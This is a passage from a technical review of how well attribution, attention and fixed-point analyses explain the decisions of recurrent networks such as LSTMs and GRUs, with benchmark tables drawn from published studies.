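For longer texts, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, assembled test documents from ten sentences taken from different sources, such as newsgroup posts on 20 topics. If the network assigns the whole document to "electronics", the word with the highest score should come from a sentence that was originally in an electronics post. In a second task, an LSTM predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should be the subject. These are the results for LSTMs, with the agreement figures taken from correct predictions:

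| Method | Newsgroups | Yelp reviews | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 79% | 91% | 86% |
| Murdoch and Szlam's method | 77% | 92% | 86% |
| Occlusion of single words | 60% | 74% | 86% |
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 85% | 78% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 81% | 73% |
| Plain gradient | 25% | 67% | 63% |
| Random word | 22% | 70% | 27% |

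LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the network's output on short pieces of the text. It does best on topics, where a few telling words are enough, and poorly on subject-verb agreement, where the subject and the verb can be further apart than the pieces are long. Always choosing the last word before the verb would score 66% on agreement, so LIMSSE and the plain gradient do little or no better than that rule.

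Murdoch and Szlam's method is the most relevant to gates, because it scores words by what remains after the later forget gates. It is among the best methods for LSTMs, but Poerner and colleagues do not recommend it, because it follows only the additive route through the cell and misses information that takes other routes. They found it less consistent on GRUs, and suggest this is because GRUs often reorganize their memory abruptly. Hao's automaton network shows the same weakness in extreme form, since nothing in that network remains after a forget gate.

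The expected answers in these tests are likely, but not certain, to be correct. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is good evidence for a plural verb even though it isn't a noun. Poerner and colleagues therefore consider the percentages more useful for comparing methods than for measuring absolute accuracy.

### Signals early in a long sequence

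In the tests so far, the inputs were short or the important words could be anywhere. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, deliberately varied the position of the signal. Each sequence had 100 steps of 100 values, all random noise except for a block of values that they raised for one class and lowered for the other. They scored how well the gradient at each value matched the input that contained the block. The score also counts the noise, so even a gradient map that marked the block perfectly would score well below 1.

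| Position of the block | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: map score | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |
| Different in each example | 49.1% | 0.000 | 77.6% | 0.104 |

The LSTM's gradients were largest at the last few steps wherever the block was. Ismail and colleagues call this vanishing saliency and trace it to the forget gate, which scales the gradient at each step back through the cell. Their formula also applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, but on the path through the cell those factors apply only once, at the end. A network whose forget gates are practically 1, like Hao's counter network, therefore wouldn't have this bias on that path.

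With the block at the start, the LSTM's accuracy was close to guessing, so it had not learned to use the signal, and a map that ignores the block may be correct. The same is true when the position varied. The evidence for a misleading map comes from the block in the middle, because the LSTM must have used it to reach 98.6% accuracy. The map may mislead partly because a gradient measures sensitivity to one value at a time. An LSTM can respond weakly to each of many early values whose effects add up, and more strongly to late noise that mostly cancels out.

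A test on brain scans avoids the problem of the untrained signal. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize which task people were performing in the scanner, using recordings that ended with a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the values that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from it. Removing those values lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percentage points, while removing the values picked out by a different network's map lowered it by 6.

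That other network had input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose. At each step, the LSTM receives a learned weighted mixture of all the inputs so far instead of only the current one. This gives the gradient a short route from the end of the sequence to every input. But because this changes the network, the better map explains a new model, not the original LSTM. The gates also become harder to read, because the input gate at step 80 now also controls information from earlier steps.

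In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues from the same group tested gradient methods, occlusion and several others on ten kinds of planted signal. They included only networks with more than 95% accuracy, which answers the objection that the LSTM may never have learned the signal. For the LSTM, masking the highest-ranked values lowered accuracy no more clearly than masking values in random order. Across architectures, the methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every value within them as important. Ismail and colleagues got better maps by first scoring each time step and then scoring each value within the steps that passed a threshold.

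Another remedy changes the training but not the architecture. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) introduced saliency-guided training, which repeatedly replaces the inputs that have the smallest gradients with random values and penalizes the network if its output changes. On three datasets with early, middle and late signals, the LSTM's bias towards late steps disappeared. The average over all ten kinds of signal is less encouraging. The table shows how far the precision of the maps (the extent to which highlighted values belong to the signal) is above or below that of random scores.

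| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, guided training | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | -0.113 | -0.119 | -0.083 | -0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | +0.060 | +0.118 | +0.188 | +0.245 |

The plain LSTM scored below random with all six attribution methods tested, with or without guided training. A map that leaves out some planted values may still be accurate, since the network may not need them all, but that doesn't explain a map that mostly highlights noise. Input-cell attention helped more than guided training, and using both helped most.

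In tests on Mamba video models, Trędowicz and colleagues found that every method they compared with READ was biased toward the first frame in all nine combinations of dataset and model. READ showed no such bias on two of the three datasets. The backward scan reaches the first frame near the end of its pass, so this bias, like the LSTM's, favors whatever the recurrence processed most recently.

### Why the verdicts differ

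LRP is nearly perfect on subtraction, among the best methods on hybrid documents and no better than random on the automaton network. Much of this variation depends on how the network carries information, because LRP can follow content through the cell or through the candidate, as it does with brackets, but not through a gate. It can therefore work on one network and fail on another that solves the same task. Hao points out that users don't know what kind of computation a trained network performs, so they can't tell whether the method suits it. To find out, they need other evidence, such as the ablations that located the number units.

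How much this matters depends on the task. In topic classification, a method can do well by finding a few strong words, without following any interaction between them. In subtraction, the order of the inputs matters, and in "aacb" one symbol changes the effect of another. A method's average score on a set of tasks therefore depends on how many of them involve such interactions.

The network also has to use the planted signal. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted new tokens into real reviews and online comments, and let those tokens determine the label. A bidirectional LSTM trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts correctly classified an average of 99.95% of new altered texts, while the same kind of network trained only on ordinary texts scored 50%. The inserted tokens must therefore have determined the first network's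 answers.

One of the rules Bastings and colleagues used is relevant to the dispute about "aacb". Under this rule, a token indicates the class only if a second token appears somewhere in the text, and the second token alone does not indicate the class. They count both tokens as correct answers, so they agree with Hao on enabling symbols. They tested gradient methods and LIME, and found that details such as the choice of baseline, or whether the gradient is computed from the class score or the probability, could change a method's performance considerably.

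More recent work has made such tests easier to run but has not settled what they should measure. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that plants signals at known places in artificial time series, so that researchers don't have to rebuild such tests for each study. The software records where the signal is, but not whether a given network relies on it. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) make the same objection to planted signals in general in *TIMING*. They prefer to measure changes in the network's output, and they work mainly with a GRU.

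The way changes in a prediction are measured can reverse which explanation method looks better. Suppose one value raises a predicted probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both at once leaves the prediction unchanged, so a method that correctly ranked them first scores nothing. Removing them one after the other and adding up the sizes of the changes gives 0.6. Jang and colleagues compared integrated gradients, ranked by absolute size, with the newer method Extrmask on hospital records used to predict deaths. When they removed the top tenth of values together, 97.4% of the network's predictions stayed the same with integrated gradients and 93.0% with Extrmask, which favors Extrmask. When they removed 50 values one by one, the changes added up to 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.204 for Extrmask, which favors integrated gradients.

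## Tests of attribution and attention on ordinary trained networks

Most networks in use have no planted signal or hand-set weights, so experimenters can't check an explanation against a known answer and use indirect tests instead. The most common is the deletion test, which is fair on Hao's strings but less fair on sentences and sensor readings.

### Deletion, retraining and masking

An LSTM trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to a sentence with three words missing, whether or not those words mattered. Deleting words also reduces how much the network forgets. If a unit's forget gate is 0.9 at every word, cutting ten unimportant words from the middle of a review removes ten multiplications by 0.9, so whatever the unit stored earlier is almost three times as large at the end as it would have been. Replacing the words with zero vectors keeps the number of steps the same, but each zero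 vector still triggers an update, and the network may never have seen such an input in training.

Redundancy causes a different error. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting "great" changes nothing, so a correct explanation that names "great" fails the test. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe two standard measures that can be applied here:

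```
Fid+ = accuracy on full inputs - accuracy with the explanation removed     (higher is better)
Fid- = accuracy on full inputs - accuracy with only the explanation kept   (lower is better)
```

On this review, the explanation "great" scores 0 on both measures, which is a failure on the first and a perfect result on the second. The word is sufficient for the verdict but not necessary, which a single deletion score can't show.

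Retraining is one way to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, the experimenter removes the top-ranked inputs from the data and trains a new network on what is left, so that gaps are normal for it. However, if an explanation method tends to mark the openings of positive reviews and the endings of negative ones, the new network can identify the class from the positions of the gaps. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either, because a network trained without "great" will learn to use "superb". It also tests a different network from the one that made the decision, as happened with Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained sentiment classifiers.

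Zheng and colleagues propose a milder treatment. They fine-tune one copy of the network on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share β of each input, and use that copy to test every explanation method. The masks are random, so they carry no information about the class. During the test, they remove a random part of the explanation, but never more than a share β of the input. For example, if β is 10% and the explanation covers 40 words of a 100-word text, removing half of the explanation would delete 20 words, so the cap reduces this to 10.

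F-Fidelity was tested by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method, which gave a known ranking from better to worse. It recovered this ranking more reliably than earlier measures on images, time series and text, whereas plain deletion sometimes gave higher scores to random explanations than to ones that matched the expected answer. The test assumes that the uncorrupted method was faithful. Partial removal can also make redundancy harder to detect. If an explanation consists of "great" and "superb", and either word is sufficient for the prediction, removing half of the explanation always leaves one sufficient word.

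### The attention debate

Deletion tests change the input, but researchers can also change an internal weight directly and check whether the output changes. In 2019, three groups did this with attention weights. Most of their models placed attention on top of a recurrent encoder, so the debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions is the closest precedent for the claim that gates do.

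In these classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM or GRU produces one hidden state per word, and the attention layer combines them:

```
attention weights   a_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_T)),   s_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)
weighted state      h_a = a_1 h_1 + ... + a_T h_T
prediction          y   = σ(θ · h_a)
```

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and papers often displayed them as a heat map over the words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the map is faithful, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and replacing the weights with very different ones should change the prediction.

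They measured the first property with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. For comparison, they used an encoder that processes each word separately. Ranges in the table cover the two classes.

| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | Separate words: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leaving a word out |
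|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

They computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so those scores don't include a word's effect on the weights, much as the unrolled sum leaves out a token's effect on later gates. They also left a word out and ran the network again, which lets the weights change, but the agreement was no better.

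The most informative comparison in the table is between the two encoders. When each state depends on only one word, a weight on the state is nearly a weight on the word. An LSTM's state at "waste" also contains information from surrounding words, so a high weight there doesn't mean the word itself was decisive.

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's states and changed only the attention weights. In one film review, the highest weight was on "waste" and the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive verdict. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Such alternatives were common.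 The main exception was notes that the model classified as diabetic, where shuffling did change the output, probably because a few specific terms determine the classification.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and left the encoder unchanged. Their recurrent models used bidirectional GRUs to sort Yahoo questions by topic and to predict ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the version that attends to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of cases, though this was more often than removing a random sentence did. Serrano and Smith recognize that the number is small partly because of redundancy. A question about sports, for example, may mention sports in several sentences, any one of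 which is enough to identify the topic.

They therefore also removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the items with the most attention first should change the decision after few removals. Ranking items by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often took fewer. Across 16 models with recurrent or convolutional encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. This comparison favors gradients somewhat, because a gradient with respect to a weight directly estimates the effect of changing that weight. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Models with recurrent encoders and word-level attention often kept their decision until a large share of the items was gone, which suggests that the recurrence had spread the evidence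 over many states.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Training fits the attention layer and the encoder to each other, but no model produces the weights inserted by hand, separately for each text. The search also has too much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and it is easy to find many sets of 179 weights that combine into the same single number. Finding another explanation also doesn't show that the first one is false.

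They replaced the search with four tests on LSTM classifiers. The first fixed all attention weights at the same value. This hardly reduced performance on two news datasets, so they dropped both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." One of the two was the newsgroups task, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. The second test trained eight models from different random starts to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on the Stanford sentences but differed widely between runs on notes on patients without diabetes.

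In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the LSTM's attention weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. In the fourth, they trained a complete second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the first one's. The table gives F1 scores, and both adversarial rows come from the same setting.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Stanford sentences | IMDB |
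|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarial weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Isolated words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Isolated words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Isolated words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
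| Isolated words, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the adversary performed about as well as the original with very different weights. The average divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.58 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. On the diabetes notes, the adversary lost accuracy at this setting, but a less extreme one, with a divergence of 0.41, did not. A consistently trained adversary is therefore possible. But the simple network mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights, while the original LSTM's weights gave it the best or nearly the best results on every dataset.

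This shows that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. It doesn't show that they are faithful, because the simple network tests whether the weights mark words that are useful for the task, not whether the LSTM relied on those words. Murdoch and Szlam's phrase classifier had the same limitation. The adversary is also weaker evidence against faithfulness than it seems, because it is a separate network and its attention may be part of how it works. Hao's counter and automaton networks similarly give identical answers with opposite forget gates.

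The shuffling experiment is harder to dismiss. The objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter call "not a primitive" would apply to any ablation, since every ablation puts a network into a state it would not have computed itself. If a model's output barely changes when its attention weights are rearranged, the output didn't depend much on their arrangement. It is still unclear whether the evidence was redundant or the weights were irrelevant. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the results should make researchers hesitate to look for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

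*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerns simple bidirectional LSTM classifiers. It also describes a training method that lowers the attention on chosen words while the model still relies on them, so developers can deliberately make attention misleading. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), other researchers have argued that attention explains more in language tasks other than classification, and the question is still open.

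### From attention weights to gates

The 2019 experiments changed attention weights but not the encoders' gates, so any conclusion about gates is an inference. Part of that inference is straightforward because a gate, like an attention weight, multiplies a value that already mixes information from several words.

The argument about alternative weights has a counterpart for gates. In the three-token example, forget gates of 0.9 and 0.5 at the second and third tokens left the cell at -0.115. With everything else fixed, forget gates of 0.5 and 0.98 give exactly the same value. The unit discards half of its memory at token 3 with the first pair of gates, but at token 2 with the second.

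But in a real LSTM, the rest of the network wouldn't stay fixed. Between the two tokens the cell would hold 0.25 instead of 0.49, which would change the hidden value and then the gates and candidates of every connected unit at token 3. Jain and Wallace could swap attention weights without changing the states that those weights multiply. Doing the same with gates requires freezing the rest of the network, which takes it further from anything training produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is therefore stronger for gates. However, a gate setting also affects every later step, so an experimenter can check more than the final output.

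A null result is also weaker evidence about gates than about attention weights, because setting an attention weight to zero removes a whole position from the weighted state, while closing a gate affects one unit at one step. In the English model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, no single unit was needed to choose the verb in short sentences, so forcing one gate open would probably change nothing, whatever information the unit carried. A fair version of the experiment would start with units that ablation has shown to matter, such as the two long-range number units, change their gates at one word, and let the rest of the network recompute.

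The equal-weights test is easier to apply to gates. If fixing every gate at its average over the dataset left performance unchanged, the gates' variation from word to word couldn't explain much. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that language models would perform worse with fixed gates, but their experiments removed the gates altogether instead of holding them constant.

### Disagreement on the same network

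Jain and Wallace's first test assumes that gradients and word removal are a standard that attention ought to match. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, questioned this by comparing attribution methods with one another. They used the same kind of bidirectional LSTM and a transformer called DistilBERT, with 500 texts from each dataset. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, the methods included DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input. These are the values of Kendall's τ for the LSTM:

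| Dataset | LIME and integrated gradients | LIME and DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Attention and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Stanford sentences | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

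Agreement among the attribution methods, averaged over all tasks, was 0.43 on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. On the LSTM, it was fairly high for the sentiment of single texts and much lower when the network had to compare two texts. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), likewise found strong correlations on the LSTM only for simple tasks with one text. Most methods can find the few strong words that often determine sentiment, but whether one sentence contradicts another depends on combinations of words, and methods that divide credit among those words differently will rank them differently.

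Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods doesn't measure their quality. Several rankings of the words may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together produce a contradiction, either could be ranked first. Methods can also agree because they share a mistake, as gradient times input and LRP did on Hao's automaton network, where both credited only the last symbol.

The size of the disagreement depends on the measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied six methods to an LSTM that classified news by topic, and compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. This sounds dramatic, but it is a strict criterion, and two random rankings of 44 words would score about 2%. When only membership of the top 11 counted,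 the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their words, compared with 25% expected by chance. Methods based on gradients generally agreed with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP, which both work by removing parts of the input. (KernelSHAP estimates an input's average effect over many combinations of the other inputs.)

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) reports that agreement rose considerably with a more suitable correlation measure, and also with regularization, a constraint applied during training. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how researchers measure it, and some from the network.

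*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the stricter view that a difference between two methods is informative only if they share the same baseline, the same way of removing inputs and the same definition of what they are measuring. By that standard, most reported disagreements aren't real disagreements. In the made-up unit that reads "not good", occlusion gave "good" a score of -0.02, which is the effect of deleting the word. LRP gave it +0.73, which is the word's share of the candidate when the gate is fixed. Both calculations are correct, but a user who wants to know what would have happened without "good" needs the occlusion score. Averaging the two would produce a number with no clear meaning.

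### Randomized weights

A method that explains a network should give a different result if the network changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks based on this idea, which Chaszczewicz reviews. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on randomly assigned labels. If the attribution map looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the network learned. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. For several others, the map of a handwritten zero still traced the digit when the network had trained on random labels and could do no better than guess. The similarity was partly visual, since some numerical measures did distinguish maps that looked alike.

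These experiments used image classifiers, where edges stand out under almost any weights. Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that a failed check therefore depends on the combination of method, network and task, and doesn't prove that the method generally ignores the weights. For the same reason, the results don't automatically apply to LSTMs.

The LSTM equations imply a version of the same problem. With small random weights and no bias terms, every forget gate is close to 0.5, so whatever the network stored ten words ago has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size. A heat map of the unrolled sum, or of REAT's scores, would then highlight the last few words of any text. If the trained network's map also highlights the last few words, it may reflect the architecture as much as anything the network learned. Comparing it with the untrained network's map takes one extra run and would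 serve the same purpose as probing a randomized network.

### What complete scores leave out

Some limits apply however carefully a method is implemented. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a faithfulness-style criterion. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline. Integrated gradients have both properties.

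A case with a single input shows how these properties can conflict with faithfulness. Take two models and a baseline of 0:

```
model A:   f(x) = x             f(0) = 0,   f(1) = 1,   slope at 1 = 1
model B:   f(x) = 4x - 3x²      f(0) = 0,   f(1) = 1,   slope at 1 = -2
```

At x = 1, completeness requires a score of 1 for both models. But a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, so someone who sees only the score can only guess which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models that sum one such function per input, as long as the method gives a score of zero to inputs that a function ignores. The example doesn't depend on the architecture, so it applies to any recurrent network that can approximate both curves.

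The example shows that a complete and linear method can't be relied on to predict the effect of small changes unless something more is known about the model. The scores can still be correct as an account of the difference from the baseline, and on Hao's counter network integrated gradients came close to the best possible deletion result. The example also doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete. The plain gradient distinguishes A from B, but it is useless for predicting what happens when x drops to 0. Rerunning the model with the changed input measures either effect directly.

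### Time-series results from 2026

Attribution is also difficult in time series because neighboring inputs often depend on each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) studies this problem with models that forecast from the values at two time steps, x1 and x2. In the first case, x2 equals δx1 plus noise. Model f1 uses only x2, while f2 uses both values, so an explanation should give x1 no credit under f1 and some under f2. In the second case there is no noise, and model f3 adds to f1 a term proportional to x2 - δx1. This term is always zero on real data, so f3 makes the same forecasts as f1, and the paper holds that x1 should again get no credit.

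| Method | Credit to the first value: f1 (should be 0) | f2 (should be above 0) | f3 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT replaces a removed value with one that is realistic given the rest of the series, and Dynamask replaces it with a blurred version of the series. Neither method attributes importance to the first value under f3, but FIT misses the real dependence in f2 and Dynamask barely detects it.

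The paper argues from this that a single score per input can't show which other inputs a dependence passes through. It proposes a table with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time step. The general argument applies well to gated networks, since separate scores for "not" and "good" can't show that one word changed the effect of the other. Contextual decomposition reports interactions separately for this reason.

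The paper's own case is weaker. Its abstract attributes the failure to how methods compute scores, not to the format, but a later section calls the failure representational. According to its proof sketch, SHAP must credit the first value in a case like f1, but KernelSHAP gave that value a score of 0.00 in the paper's own experiment. For a series with one variable and one forecast, the proposed table shrinks to one number per time step, which is the format the paper criticizes. Without noise, each value determines the other, so by the paper's definition the second value wouldn't count as an influence either, even though f1 uses only that value. Whether f3 depends on the first value is also partly a question of purpose, since an engineer worried about a faulty sensor needs to know that changing the first value alone would change the forecast. All the models are linear formulas, and none is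 recurrent.

In a larger comparison, *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on recommendation models, which use a person's history to predict, for example, whether they will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. To avoid unfamiliar inputs, they used much the same approach as F-Fidelity. They took the explanations from one network, then measured the effect of removing inputs using a second network with the same design, trained with 5% of its inputs missing at random. They sorted each history by importance, divided it into about 20 groups, and removed one group at a time. They then correlated the groups' importance scores with the predicted probability after each removal, where a perfect result is -1.

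| Method | Network | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | Films, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Convolutional | -0.97 | -0.91 | -0.95 |
| GradientSHAP | Convolutional | -0.99 | -0.94 | -0.79 |
| LIME | Convolutional | -0.58 | -0.22 | -0.90 |
| Attention tracing | Plain transformer | +0.93 | +0.18 | -0.95 |
| Attention tracing | SASRec (transformer) | +0.38 | +0.14 | -0.03 |
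| Attention tracing | BERT4Rec (transformer) | -0.75 | -0.53 | -0.94 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | Plain transformer | -0.83 | -0.31 | -0.99 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | SASRec (transformer) | -0.95 | -0.98 | -0.90 |

Attention tracing, which combines the attention weights of all layers, produces rankings that range from nearly perfect to nearly reversed. Pandey and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful. But they scored integrated gradients and GradientSHAP only on the convolutional network and attention tracing only on transformers, so differences between those scores may reflect the networks as well as the methods. The comparison within transformers is better evidence, because weighting attention by its gradient improved the score in every setting, often by a wide margin.

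The measure also averages the probabilities over all test histories before computing the correlation, so a method could score close to -1 and still explain many individual recommendations badly. The good results for gradients don't carry over to LSTMs, because none of the networks in the benchmark is recurrent. In an LSTM, the gradient passes back through the forget gates and tends to favor the latest steps.

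## Recovering the whole computation of a recurrent network

Attribution scores don't describe how a network combined its inputs. Some researchers have instead looked for a short description of everything a trained network computes, such as "it adds up the opinion words." If accurate, such a description would explain all the network's decisions in the same terms.

### Fixed points and linearization

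One way to find such a description is to treat the whole recurrent update, gates included, as a single function F that turns the previous state and the current input into the next state. A fixed point is a state h* that does not change when the network receives no input, so F(h*, 0) = h*. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. Researchers look for fixed points by starting from states that the network visited on real data and searching numerically for nearby states that barely change from one step to the next.

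Close to a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the update:

```
h_t - h*  ≈  J_rec (h_(t-1) - h*)  +  J_inp x_t
```

The matrix J_rec gives the effect of a small change in each old state value on each new one, and J_inp does the same for the input. Along certain directions, called the eigenvectors of J_rec, each step multiplies a displacement from h* by a number λ. The displacement shrinks to about 37% after 1/|ln λ| steps, which is about 9 words for a λ of 0.9 and about 1,000 words for 0.999. If λ is almost exactly 1 in one direction and smaller in all others, the fixed points can form a line, called a line attractor. The state then keeps its position along the line and drifts back to the line when pushed off.

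J_rec covers every path from the old state to the new one, including the paths through the gates that the unrolled sum leaves out. But it combines the gates' effects with all the others, so the individual gates can no longer be distinguished.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) analysed LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and a one-gate design called the Update Gate RNN, each trained on three sets of reviews. In the LSTM for Yelp reviews, the activity of single units looked impossible to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. The paper doesn't report how many units the networks had. In an untrained LSTM the variation was spread over many more directions, so training had concentrated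 it.

The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points in this LSTM, close to a single curve that ran in the same direction as the output weights. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. Displacements along the curve lasted roughly 1,000 words, while the average review had about 175.

Take the three-word review "Delicious, awful service", with made-up values for each word's push:

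| Word | Push along the line | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| delicious | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| awful | -2.2 | -0.7 |
| service | 0 | -0.7 |

The state ends on the negative side, so the verdict is negative. According to this account, the verdict would have been positive without "awful" and still negative without "service", and changing the order of the words would have made no difference. Anyone can check these predictions by running the network on the changed reviews.

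To measure the fit, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next state with the linear prediction from the nearest fixed point. The error was typically around 10% of the length of the state vector. This is a lenient test, because every prediction starts from the LSTM's true state. The state also moves little at neutral words, so predicting no change might have scored well. When the researchers ran the linear version through whole reviews, small errors accumulated and it classified far less accurately than the LSTM. The line therefore roughly describes how the LSTM works but can't replace it.

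Gates don't provide this explanation, since the plain networks had none and most of them also developed a line attractor. The plain network for Yelp reviews also had an unstable oscillation. Adding up words doesn't require a recurrent network. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, reached 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks. But on Yelp the gated networks must do more than add, and the researchers suspected that the extra computation involved phrases such as "not bad".

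### How "not" changes the next word

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the part of the computation that was still unexplained. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews, accuracy fell by about 4 points, close to the accuracy of a bag-of-words model. They then trained networks on a small artificial language in which "good" counts +1, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the sign of the next four.

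In these networks, "not" and "extremely" pushed the state sideways, off the line. J_inp has different values there, so the next word has a different effect. "Good" moved the state by +1 when the state was on the line, by +2 after "extremely" and by -1 after "not". The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and for four words after "not", as long as each effect was supposed to last.

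For a GRU trained on real Yelp reviews, the researchers searched the 10,000 most common words for those that changed J_inp the most. They found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious words such as "two" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words pushed the state. Negations lay on one side and intensifiers on the other, and the effects faded within a few words.

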